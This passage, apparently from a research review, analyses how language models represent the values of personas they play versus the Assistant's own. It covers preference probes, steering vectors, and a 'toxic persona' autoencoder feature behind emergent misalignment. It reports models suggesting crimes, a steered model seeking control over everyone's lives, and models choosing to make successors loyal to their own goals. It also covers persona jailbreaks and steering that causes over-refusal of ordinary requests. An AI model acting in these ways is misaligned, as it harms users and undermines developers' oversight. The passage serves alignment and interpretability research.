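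Each probe's errors are biased towards the persona it was trained on. A probe trained on the mathematician slightly overestimates how much the slacker likes maths. If the Assistant's values remained active while the model played a villain, probes trained on other personas should also be biased towards the Assistant. They are somewhat, but slightly less than towards the mathematician and about as much as towards Aura or the strategist. These directions therefore give no sign that the Assistant's values stay active under every role.

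The probes' weights look much less alike than their predictions, with an average cosine of only 0.09 between two personas' probes. A low cosine can be misleading, though, as it was for Ying and colleagues' truth probes. Training on a mixture of personas improved transfer. With 2,000 tasks in total, the average correlation for a persona left out of training was 0.49 when the tasks came from one persona and 0.71 when they came from four. One would expect this if each persona's probe combined a shared signal with features specific to that persona, and training on a mixture helped separate the two.

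### Steering a persona's choices

Next, the researchers put two tasks in a prompt, added the Assistant's preference direction at the tokens of one task, and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. They did this at layer 23 of 62, with changes of up to 6% of the activation's usual length. When Gemma played Kross, its probability of choosing a given task rose from 6% when they steered against the task to 94% when they steered towards it. The same direction controlled the choices of every persona they tested, for both harmful and harmless tasks.

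Steering only one of the two tasks had about half as much effect, and the effect depended on the persona. For a pair of harmless tasks, steering towards one hardly ever made the Assistant choose it more than half the time, while Kross chose it more than 70% of the time. The Assistant may already like both tasks about as much as it can, so its preferences would have less room to rise than Kross's.

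The strong effect appeared only in the later work. In the earlier write-up, steering shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even on pairs where the model was already undecided. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, because the earlier probe came from layer 31 and the later sweep found that steering works best between layers 17 and 26. The researchers also settled on the final steering strength of 6% after seeing the results.

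In a further experiment, Gilg and colleagues ran the model on a pair of tasks in one order, copied its activation at the end of the user's turn, and pasted it into a run with the order reversed. Copying at a single layer between 28 and 34 changed the choice more than half the time, while copying at layer 24 or 35 almost never did. So between the steering and the choice, the model seems to evaluate the tasks at their own tokens, store its choice at the end of the turn, and then use it to begin the reply.

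The stored choice has two parts, one tied to the preferred task and the other presumably an instruction like "pick the second one". In one set of prompts, copying the activation changed the model's choice 84% of the time. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, it still did so 31% of the time. The rest of the effect required the preferred task to be present. In the stories about Carla's coffee, the network similarly retrieved a position in the order first and then the word.

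### Does the direction track preference or obedience?

Gilg and colleagues also steered whole replies to open questions and had another model rate how evil they were. Steering towards the preference direction raised Kross's rating from 3.14 to 4.9. Steering the other way made him sound more like the Assistant. The same steering left the Assistant's rating at about 1, the bottom of the scale. The researchers conclude that the direction amplifies whichever persona is active and has no evil content of its own.

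A simpler explanation is that the direction tracks how faithfully the model follows its persona prompt. An Assistant with no persona prompt has no part to play. One published example fits this explanation well. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model broke character and praised empathy, while the steered model stayed in character and praised "a perfectly timed misfortune". Some of the rise in the rating may therefore come from steering the model into playing Kross when it otherwise would not have.

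The researchers' main reply is that steering on a task's tokens can make Kross choose against his prompt. When they offered him a harmful task and a harmless one and steered towards the harmless one, he picked it. If the direction only increased obedience to the persona prompt, steering on either task's tokens should have moved him towards the harmful one.

This rules out a general increase in obedience, but not a narrower explanation in which the direction marks a particular task as the one the model is supposed to do. In that case, adding the mark to a harmless task would make Kross choose it, whatever his prompt asked for. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't exclude every explanation based on following instructions.

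Two other results count against the narrower version too. With the maths problem about cheese, the prompt gave the character a love of cheese and a dislike of maths but didn't settle which should win, yet the probe's score still followed the model's choices. Researchers also trained characters into the weights of Llama 3.1 8B models, using the same Open Character Training as in the experiments with historical figures. These models had no persona prompt to obey, but a probe trained on the ordinary Llama still predicted each character's preferences better than the correlation between the two models' utilities would. The researchers reported the best of five layers for each character, which makes the probe look somewhat better than it is.

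Their remaining arguments are weaker. Moving Kross's prompt to an earlier message hardly reduced the effect of steering, but the prompt was still in the conversation. They trained the original probe without a persona prompt, but they admit that the Assistant's preferences might happen to align with a feature for compliance. Steering also changes how readily the Assistant refuses requests, and at both extremes the Assistant refused ordinary requests, which is hard to describe as obedience.

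For a character like Kross, preference and obedience are difficult to separate even in principle. He exists only because a prompt describes what he likes, so doing what he likes is also doing what the prompt asks. The same worry applies less directly to the Assistant, whose preferences come from training that rewards a model for doing the tasks it is supposed to do. Tests on the Assistant would be most useful where its preferences have no obvious source in its training. For instance, Wang and Lobanova's models preferred questions that would elicit the kind of text they write when free to choose their subject.

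A commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggested that the direction instead represents whatever the next part of the text is likely to be about. The author replied that the probe scores one task at a time, in prompts that offer no choice. That is a good answer for the probe's scores, but it doesn't cover steering, which uses prompts with two tasks. There, making one task more prominent could be enough to change the choice.

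### Where the sharing breaks down

The most serious limits come from Qwen 3.5 122B, the larger of the two main models. A probe predicted its utilities even better than Gemma's, with a correlation of 0.946, but steering along the probe's direction gave almost no control over its choices. The probability of choosing the steered task changed by 6 percentage points between negative and positive steering, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't help. The test was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen's architecture may also be part of the reason, because it sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and other researchers have found that steering a single direction tends to work less well in such models.

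Transfer failed in Qwen too when the researchers trained a cruel persona into its weights. They fine-tuned it on 1,485 examples, half of them sadistic replies and half bad medical or financial advice, and the resulting model picked the harmful task in 78% of mixed pairs. The table compares it with the two other personas whose preferences oppose the Assistant's:

| Model and persona | How the researchers created the persona | Assistant probe's correlation with the persona's utilities |
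|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Damien Kross | Prompt | +0.243 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, secretly malicious adviser | Fine-tuning | +0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B, sadist | Fine-tuning, plus a persona prompt during the test | −0.10 |

A probe trained on the sadist did no better on the Assistant (+0.05). That probe reached 0.71 on the sadist's own utilities, so noise can't fully explain the low score. The fine-tuning may have created preferences that the network represents differently. This would fit the experiments on truth, where emergent misalignment changed the readings more than an ordinary role did.

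The malicious Llama shows that fine-tuning doesn't always prevent transfer, so model size could be what matters. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model might have to compress several personas' preferences into one shared representation, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. If so, results from Gemma may not apply to the largest models. The comparison can't show whether size is the cause, because it includes only one model of each size and each was fine-tuned differently.

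Even in Gemma, other directions also carry information about preferences. The researchers removed the first direction from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. The new probes predicted utilities almost as well as the original on topics in their training data, but failed on other topics. The second direction also tracked the preferences of various personas about as well as the first (a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58).

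Gemma's choices barely depend on the first direction. When the researchers ablated it at every token, 98 to 99% of choices stayed the same, whereas ablating random directions changed 4% to 25% of them. Their simplest explanation is that the choices depend on many other directions, some of which overlap with the random ones. This matters for any attempt to edit values, because adding the direction can control Gemma's choices but removing it doesn't remove the preferences.

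### Every persona is enacted

All the persona prompts are written in the second person, as in "You are Damien Kross," and the model then chooses tasks as that character. The experiments therefore compare the Assistant's preferences with those of characters the model plays, and don't test characters it only describes.

The results therefore can't show whether the direction is shared, with an owner marker, or speaker-relative, since the probe should work on Kross in either case. Having the user and the Assistant discuss a novel in which Kross is a character would distinguish the two. On the Assistant's tokens about Kross's plans, the probe would show Kross's preferences if the direction was shared, and the Assistant's if it was speaker-relative.

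The zone experiments by Berg and Kaiser come closer to testing a described person. When the model had to predict which zone Maya would choose, steering her visits influenced the prediction more than steering the model's own visits. This adds to the evidence that the network's processing depends partly on whose experience it was. But Maya had no settled preferences, only good or bad visits. The two sets of results are also hard to combine, because Gemma 3 27B, which gave the clearest results with Kross, was one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of steering on later choices.

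## Values shown unprompted, assigned by a prompt or ascribed to other people

Gilg and colleagues measured how much a model prefers one task to another, but different values can produce the same preference. Kross, for example, might pick a harmful request because he enjoys power or because he craves excitement. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied named values instead. They compared the activations of a model that shows a value unprompted with those of a model prompted to show it.

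They used ten values from a theory summarised in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021). The values form a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones far apart. Self-direction, stimulation (excitement and novelty) and hedonism lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. Power and achievement lie opposite benevolence, which is concern for people close to you, and universalism, which is concern for everyone and for nature. Marta the engineer's loyalty would count as benevolence.

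### One vector with a prompt and one without

Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening questions that people had asked chatbots. They had small open models answer them both with an empty system prompt and with one that assigned a value, as in "You value Stimulation", and defined it. GPT-4o-mini then classified the replies by whether they expressed the value, and agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time. For example, it classified a reply that gave a user steps for increasing their salary as expressing achievement, but not a reply that told a user to stop measuring their worth by their productivity.

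For each value and condition, the researchers averaged the activations over each reply and took a difference in means:

*v* = *h̄*_expressed − *h̄*_unexpressed

As an invented example, suppose an activation has only two entries. Without a prompt, replies that express stimulation average (5, 2) and the others average (2, 1), so the unprompted vector, which is the difference, is (3, 1). With the prompt, the averages are (6, 5) and (4, 1), so the prompted vector is (2, 4). The two vectors are 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.71.

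To find out what a vector *u* contains that another vector *w* lacks, the researchers subtracted the part of *u* that lies along *w*:

*u*_remainder = *u* − [(*u·w*) / (*w·w*)] *w*

In the example, *u·w* is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. Removing the prompted vector from the unprompted one gives (3, 1) − (10/20)(2, 4) = (2, −1). Removing the unprompted vector from the prompted one gives (2, 4) − (10/10)(3, 1) = (−1, 3). Each remainder is at right angles to the vector removed and 71% as long as the vector it came from. The percentage is the same for both because it depends only on the angle between the two original vectors.

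The researchers also used singular value decomposition to find a shared axis for what the two vectors have in common. Here, that axis is the line that best fits both vectors at once. In the example, it points along (0.64, 0.77), and the unprompted vector extends 2.7 along it and the prompted one 4.4. Along the perpendicular axis, which shows how the vectors differ, they extend 1.7 and 1.0 in opposite directions. This method finds a "shared" axis for any two vectors, so only further evidence can show that the axis means anything.

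### What the vectors do to a model's answers

The main test was Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, for example "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. Han and colleagues used a six-point scale. They also had the model answer freely and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 10. The table shows how much steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores for the target value, averaged over ten values and five languages:

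| Vector added | Questionnaire | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, with the prompted vector projected out | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, with the unprompted vector projected out | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector keeps 73% of its effect after the subtraction, and the unprompted one keeps 27%. Han and colleagues infer that the prompted vector contains something extra that helps it steer. But in free answers both vectors keep about half their effect, so for Qwen the evidence for something extra comes mainly from the questionnaire. The evidence is stronger in Llama 3.1 8B, where the unprompted remainder had almost no effect on free answers and the prompted one raised scores by about 0.7 at the stronger of two settings.

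The questionnaire gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose which layer to steer. But the vectors also worked in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, where steering with the unprompted power vector increased power-seeking by 6.6% and steering with the unprompted benevolence vector reduced it by 3.2%.

Han and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the same activations, and these classified replies with an F1 score of about 0.95 (1 is perfect). Steering Qwen along the probes' weights raised unprompted value scores by only 1.72, compared with 2.41 for the difference in means, so a direction that detects a value well isn't necessarily the best one for changing it.

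### What the two vectors share

The shared axes roughly reproduce Schwartz's circle, which is the best evidence that they are meaningful. When Han and colleagues plotted the ten shared axes in two dimensions, which captured 72.5% of their variation, related values clustered together. The axes fit the theory's four broad groups fairly well, with an R² of 0.6 to 0.7. The axes for how the vectors differ did not form a circle like this.

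Experiments on individual neurons gave similar results, at least in the larger models. The researchers sorted neurons by whether their output lies along the axis shared by the prompted and unprompted vectors or along one of the two opposite directions that separate them. Amplifying the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 on average, compared with 0.86 for neurons specific to the prompted vector and 0.39 for those specific to the unprompted one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, amplifying any of the three kinds lowered scores on average. Using an automated method for explaining neurons, the researchers found a recognisable connection to values in only 5 to 9% of those selected.

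The shared part seems to encode what each value means, but a network could need that without endorsing the value. You can know that ambition and kindness often conflict without being ambitious or kind. Hollowell's work on emotions also suggests caution, because much of the arrangement of emotions was already present in the token embeddings. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) treats recognising a value in a text as a separate ability from endorsing it, and recommends testing recognition first. The shared axis might help a model recognise a value whoever holds it, and so help it attribute values to others, but Han and colleagues didn't test that.

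### What a prompt adds

The prompted vector differs from the unprompted one in a similar direction for all ten values. The ten differences have an average cosine of 0.476, and their mean direction accounts for 48 to 68% of the variation among them. If prompting only made a model express more of the assigned value, the direction should change with the value. Most of what prompting adds therefore has little to do with any particular value.

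Han and colleagues interpret this common direction as general compliance with instructions. Steering along it made models better at following instructions about gender in translation, but it barely helped with strict formatting rules, which the models seemed unable to follow. It also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

Compliance may show up because of how the researchers built the vectors. When the system prompt says "You value Stimulation", replies that express stimulation also follow the instruction, while replies that don't express it ignore the instruction. The difference between the two averages therefore captures both the value and obedience. Without the prompt, there is no such instruction to obey.

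Compliance might also explain the questionnaire results. A compliant model might agree that it resembles whoever an item describes, which would raise its score for the target value without making its free answers express that value more strongly. One test is whether the prompted remainder also raises scores for the other nine values.

The two vectors also promote different words. For achievement, the prompted vector promotes obvious terms such as "success", while the unprompted one spreads its effect over a wider vocabulary. This difference mostly remained when Han and colleagues rewrote the prompts to describe behaviour, such as seeking out difficult tasks, without using the value's name or its usual keywords. On a measure of how widely a vector spreads its effect over the vocabulary, the new vectors scored 0.159, compared with 0.141 for the original prompted vectors and 0.313 for the unprompted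 ones.

A compliance direction would help separate a persona's preferences from its obedience to the persona prompt, which Gilg and colleagues couldn't fully do. Researchers could find the preference and compliance directions in one model, remove compliance from the preference direction, and test whether the remainder still predicts Kross's choices.

### The prompts tell the model what "you" value

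Han and colleagues used five prompt templates. Four assign the value to "you" or "myself". The fifth introduces a description of a person who holds the value, but it begins "Let's roleplay", so the model is meant to answer as that person. All five prompts therefore call for enactment, although the character, unlike Damien Kross, has no name or history. The unprompted condition is closer to endorsement because the model answers as the Assistant. The overlap between the vectors is therefore evidence that endorsement and enactment share part of their representation, but it doesn't show how the model represents a value it attributes to somebody else.

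Even the unprompted condition mixes the Assistant's values with the user's. A user who asks how to increase their salary already wants to get ahead, so a helpful Assistant would suggest asking for a promotion even if it had no interest in success. GPT-4o-mini labelled the content of the reply without identifying whose value it expressed. A better test of endorsement would use questions where the user's goals don't favour the value, and check whether the Assistant expresses it anyway.

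The questionnaire also makes it hard to tell whose values the steering affects. To answer an item about a woman who wants to have a good time, the model has to represent her as valuing pleasure and then compare her with itself. The researchers steered at every token, including those that describe her. A higher rating could mean that the model now describes itself as more hedonistic, that it understands the woman differently, or both. Steering only at the answer would help separate these explanations.

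The missing condition would be simple to add. A model could write about Marta in the third person, and the researcher could compute a difference in means between passages where she shows a love of novelty and passages where she doesn't. If the resulting vector lay close to the shared axis, the model would seem to use the same representation when it attributes a value as when it endorses or enacts one. But telling the model to give Marta this value would again confound the value with compliance, because the passages that show the value would also be the ones that follow the instruction. The researcher could avoid this by letting the model invent characters freely and sorting the passages afterwards.

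### The model's own choice and its predictions about people

Behavioural studies ask models about other people, but they measure answers rather than activations. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models stories in which someone witnesses a crime by a person they may know. The crimes were assault, fraud and burglary, at four levels of severity, and the offender ranged from a stranger to a family member. Each story ended with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?" Including variations in wording, there were 1,296 prompts.

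The models favoured reporting more than 90% of the time on average when asked what is right or what they would do, but predicted that people would report only about half the time. When the story was about a best friend who had broken into a home, o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right but that people would not do it, citing loyalty and the pain of betrayal. Across the models, words related to loyalty were more common in explanations of what people do than in explanations of what is right or what the model would do.

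The pattern did not hold in one of four versions of the open model OLMo. That version more often predicted that people would report a crime (75%) than judged that reporting was right (58%), and the rate at which it chose to report (60%) was close to the rate for its judgements. The accuracy of the predictions is also unclear. The researchers compared them with human annotations of 80 stories, but the annotators judged whether each crime should be reported, not whether people would report it.

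The questions "Do you report it?" and "Do people report it?" come close to comparing the values a model endorses with those it attributes to others. But the first requires the model to imagine a choice it doesn't face, and a stated choice is weaker evidence of a value than conduct. The second is about the average person, who could fail to report out of fear as easily as out of loyalty. A closer test would give the model a story that shows how Marta treats her colleagues, then ask what she would do.

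Some questionnaire studies also ask models to answer for a typical person. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) prompts models to give the number that reflects "how a typical human would answer", which is a prediction, but also to respond as an average human being and "not as an AI", which is closer to playing a role. Answers to a prompt like this can't show whether the model was describing a person or playing one.

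### Changing the point of view

Another approach keeps a dilemma the same and changes who tells it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They had a language model rewrite the posts in several ways, then asked four other models who was at fault. This gave them 129,156 judgements of the rewritten posts.

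Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, changed the verdict 7.5% of the time, about as often as it changed when the models were given the same post again. Changing the point of view changed it 24.3% of the time. At first sight, this suggests that the models judge posts written with "I" very differently from posts written with "she".

But one of the two point-of-view changes kept the first person. It only removed the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?", yet it altered 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% when the narrator became "the main person". Most of the instability can therefore arise without a switch from first to third person. In a smaller test on unedited posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, even though the people involved and the judge stayed the same.

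The model also stays in the role of judge throughout this study. The rewriting changes whose conduct it judges, but not whose values it is supposed to judge by. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick were given various personas and judged dilemmas from outside, as the narrator, or as the narrator's opponent. GPT-4o's average score was 2.72 from outside, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent, and Llama's scores followed the same order. The researchers conclude that a model playing one side tends to blame the other. Their study compares enactment with judging from outside, but it also does not test attribution, because they never asked the model judging from outside what the narrator thought.

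*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, has a similar gap. In one dilemma, an android can obtain information that would protect people, but only by shooting another android. When the researchers changed the model's role from the android to an observer, the rate at which Gemma 3 27B chose to shoot rose from 38.1% to 91.5%, while o3's fell from 87.3% to 50.0%. They still asked the observer which option "you prefer", not what the android would choose. Other changes also had large effects. In a version with dialogue from the game, replacing the characters' names with generic ones lowered o3's rate from 64.2% to 48.3%.

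### Why different answers can come from one representation

The whistleblowing researchers describe a gap between what models "internally represent and how they choose to act". But they measured only answers, and a single representation of loyalty could produce the same gap. Suppose that a network reads a story about a friend's burglary and represents the seriousness of the crime as 6 and the pull of loyalty as 5. It then answers every question by calculating

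seriousness − *w* × loyalty

and predicts or recommends reporting if the result is above zero. If the question is what is right, *w* might be 0.2, which gives 6 − 1 = 5, so the answer is yes. If the question is what people do, *w* might be 1.5, which gives 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, so the answer is no. The two answers differ, but the network has represented loyalty only once and the question has changed how much it counts. Steele and colleagues found a similar arrangement for the colour of Anna's cup.

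The models gave similar answers about what is right and what they would do, but a network could also produce similar answers from separate representations that happen to agree. The answers alone can't show whether the representations are shared or separate.

Researchers could test this in OLMo, whose activations are available, by running the same story with "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?" and copying activations from the first run into the second. If copying a small component at the question changed the answer from the model's own choice to its prediction about people, while the loyalty reading at the story's tokens stayed the same, the difference would lie in how the network uses loyalty. If the network instead kept separate representations, changing the representation of other people's loyalty should change its prediction about people but not its own choice.

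## Features shared by fictional characters and the model's own conduct

Han and colleagues chose ten values in advance and computed a vector for each. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks each activation into many parts called features, and work out afterwards what each feature represents. Researchers at OpenAI used this method to find a feature in GPT-4o that is most active on the words of villains in books and transcripts. When they strengthened it, the Assistant behaved badly too.

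### Breaking an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation *h* as a sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction *d* and a value *f* that measures how active the feature is at the current token. The constant *b* is the same for every token. "Sparse" means nearly all the *f*s are zero. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, but only 64 can be active at any one token. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes as close as possible to the original activation. Because so few features can be active at once, the sum comes closest when each feature captures something that recurs in many texts.

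To label a feature, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and read the passages where the feature is most active. If the passages are all sarcastic, they might label the feature "sarcasm". The label is a guess, which they can test by steering the model along the feature's direction.

### The persona selection model

An autoencoder can help show whether the Assistant has its own features or shares features with characters in the training text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) expect many features to be shared, because they think later training builds the Assistant from a character the network has already learned.

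This view also predicts how further training changes the Assistant. For each training example, you ask what sort of character would reply in that way, and the Assistant should become more like that character. In the most literal version, training works like Bayesian updating:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a 90% probability to the Assistant being competent and honest, 9% to it being careless and 1% to it being malicious. When asked for ordinary code, these characters would write insecure code 1%, 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. Multiplying each character's probability by its rate gives 0.009, 0.018 and 0.008, so one example of insecure code raises the probability of the malicious character from 1% to 23%. A malicious character would also do other harmful things, which could explain emergent misalignment.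 If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have written it and the probabilities would hardly change. Consistent with this, models trained on the same code with such a request in the prompt do not become broadly misaligned.

Marks and colleagues support their view with evidence from inside the network. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the chat model made from it, so later training seems to keep most of the features. They also cite Templeton and colleagues, who found features that are active when people in a text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Strengthening these features made the Assistant behave in the same ways.

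But fewer features may be shared than this evidence suggests. Features learned from human writing could be easier for people to interpret than features learned later, so researchers would find more of them. Some features appear only after later training, including ones for refusing requests and for answering questions about the model's emotions. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, features that appeared only after later training made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues think the literal Bayesian version is too strong, partly because such features exist.

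### The toxic-persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder to find out what changes when GPT-4o becomes misaligned. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and counterfeiting money.

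They had trained the autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, so its features came from a network that had not yet learned to be the Assistant. They then searched for the important ones in three steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 open-ended questions and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
2. They steered the original model along each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers, at strengths where no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
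3. They read the passages that most activated each of the ten.

Wang and colleagues named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In one passage, a German fighter pilot jokes about firing on a crowded market square. In another, from fan fiction, a schemer plans to trap the hero into marriage.

Steering the original GPT-4o along the feature made it misaligned. For example, when a prompt offered it a single wish, the steered model's response was a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the other way reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models by different amounts. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in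 the one trained on bad legal advice.

Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthens this feature. When Wang and colleagues steered the model along it before any fine-tuning, the model became better at predicting the text of every set of bad advice and worse at predicting almost every set of good advice. Fine-tuning rewards better prediction, so strengthening this existing feature is an easy way for the network to fit the bad advice.

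The feature can also become more active before the model's behaviour visibly changes. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Wang and colleagues' result is unusually direct evidence that a feature for other people's bad values can come to drive the model's own conduct. They selected features only for their effect on the Assistant and found the link to villains afterwards, so their choice of texts couldn't have created the link. Sofroniew and colleagues, by contrast, started from stories about characters and then tested whether their emotion vectors affected the Assistant.

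### Character, topic or style

The feature might represent a topic or a style of writing rather than anybody's values, and some evidence supports this. The steered model sounds like a comic-book villain, and the words the feature promotes include "killing" and "executions". Several of the other nine features have labels that describe kinds of writing, such as "scathing review" and "sarcasm in fiction". A feature for lurid prose would be active on the pilot's boasts, and strengthening it would make the Assistant's answers lurid.

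Wang and colleagues' work on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, suggests that topic isn't the whole explanation. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character with no scruples, while others present a harmful request as something like historical research. When one prompt of each kind is compared, the toxic-persona feature is more active on the character prompt 93% of the time. A feature for harmful topics should respond to both. Character prompts may also be written more luridly, so this test doesn't rule out style. But the feature also helped the model predict bad advice that was only subtly wrong and full of technical detail. That advice has little in common with the way a villain talks, so style seems unlikely to explain everything.

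A better test would use two descriptions of the same cruel act, one in the culprit's own gleeful words and one in a dry court report. If the feature represents the culprit's character, it should be active in both.

The court report would also address another problem, which is that most of the published passages quote the character, so the villain is the present speaker. A speaker-relative feature, such as "whoever is talking now is vicious", would be active on those passages and would also make the Assistant vicious during its own turn. Wang and colleagues' results therefore show that the network represents the Assistant's misconduct much as it represents a villain's speech, but not that it uses the same feature when a narrator merely says that Marta's brother is cruel.

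### What marks a character as the one speaking now

GPT-4o can process the pilot's boasts without starting to boast itself. If one feature is used both for villains in a text and for the Assistant's own misconduct, something else must determine whose conduct it affects. Wang and colleagues' steering can't show what that is, because they added the direction at every token, including the user's. Adding it only at the user's tokens could show whether, for example, the Assistant becomes suspicious of the user or still becomes malicious itself.

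The Assistant axis, which Beckmann and Butlin used in their work on changing personas, is one candidate. To compute it, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer 240 questions as each of 275 roles, and again as themselves. They then took a difference in means over the replies, as Han and colleagues did for values:

*v* = *h̄*_Assistant − *h̄*_roles

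Here *h̄*_Assistant is the average when the model answers as itself, and *h̄*_roles is the average over all the roles it fully adopted. The result lies close to the main direction along which the roles differ.

Steering a model along the Assistant axis changes how it describes itself. When prompted to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B still wrote that it came from a laboratory at Alibaba, but after being steered away from the Assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a persona.

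Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, which acts only when the model drifts too far from the Assistant:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*v·h* − *τ*, 0)

With *v* scaled to length one, *τ* is the lowest reading allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the reading *v·h* is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and the reading rises to 5. If the reading is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. On the persona jailbreaks, applying the formula cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

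The axis measures how Assistant-like the active persona is, but not what that persona values. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model playing the demon is more likely to answer a harmful question afterwards. A single reading also can't represent that Marta is loyal and her brother isn't, which would require something like the marks that link Carla to her coffee. But a shared feature could represent cruelty while the axis helped determine whether the cruelty belonged to the Assistant.

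OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes another candidate, the feature whose activity fell most in the misaligned versions of GPT-4o. It is normally active on explanatory and instructional writing. In chats, it is most active on the token just before each Assistant message. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

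This feature is also slightly active on the word "you" in a user's message and on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt. A feature that only marked references to the current speaker shouldn't respond to "you", because the user is the one speaking. So the feature might at least partly track the Assistant as a fixed identity. But it might also track tone, since strengthening it produced clear, practical advice and weakening it produced whimsical answers.

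Neither of these candidates reveals much about characters the model writes about without speaking as them. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare all three cases: the default Assistant, personas in role play, and characters in stories that the model writes. Personas in role play keep a core of features associated with the Assistant, to varying degrees, while characters in written stories lack it. Other features switch between the detached Assistant and a state of immersion in a role or story. So the network seems to represent playing Marta differently from writing about her. These results don't show that the Assistant's values stay active in role play, and Gilg and colleagues' preference probes gave no special sign that they do. The core may represent the Assistant's identity, while the role determines the preferences.

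The Assistant's preferences can also affect text outside its own turn. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss. Heads meant a task Claude prefers (working out the odds of a dice roll), and tails meant one it avoids (calculating how to poison a city's water). Claude completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the experiment, while the base model was close to even.

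If the Assistant's preferences were active only while the Assistant spoke, they shouldn't have influenced the user's report of a coin toss. Marks and colleagues suggest that later training may have strengthened the Assistant's traits in everything the network writes. Alternatively, the network may have learned to expect events to go the way the Assistant prefers.

### Learning from other people's conduct

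Another way to test for sharing is to train a model on text about someone else's conduct and see whether its own conduct changes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To some of the training sets they added news articles, research papers, stories and other documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its own goals or to its developers' goals. The table shows how often the models chose to misbehave:

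| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AIs had a small effect, and only in situations like the ones they described. The documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations and persisted after later training as a chat assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples misbehaved 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour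 that the network already represents clearly.

The results in the table come from base models, which have no stable Assistant character. When asked to choose as an AI assistant, a base model may only be predicting what AIs do, which is closer to attributing values to others than to endorsing them. It also makes sense for a network that will produce an AI character's responses to use text about AIs as information about that character.

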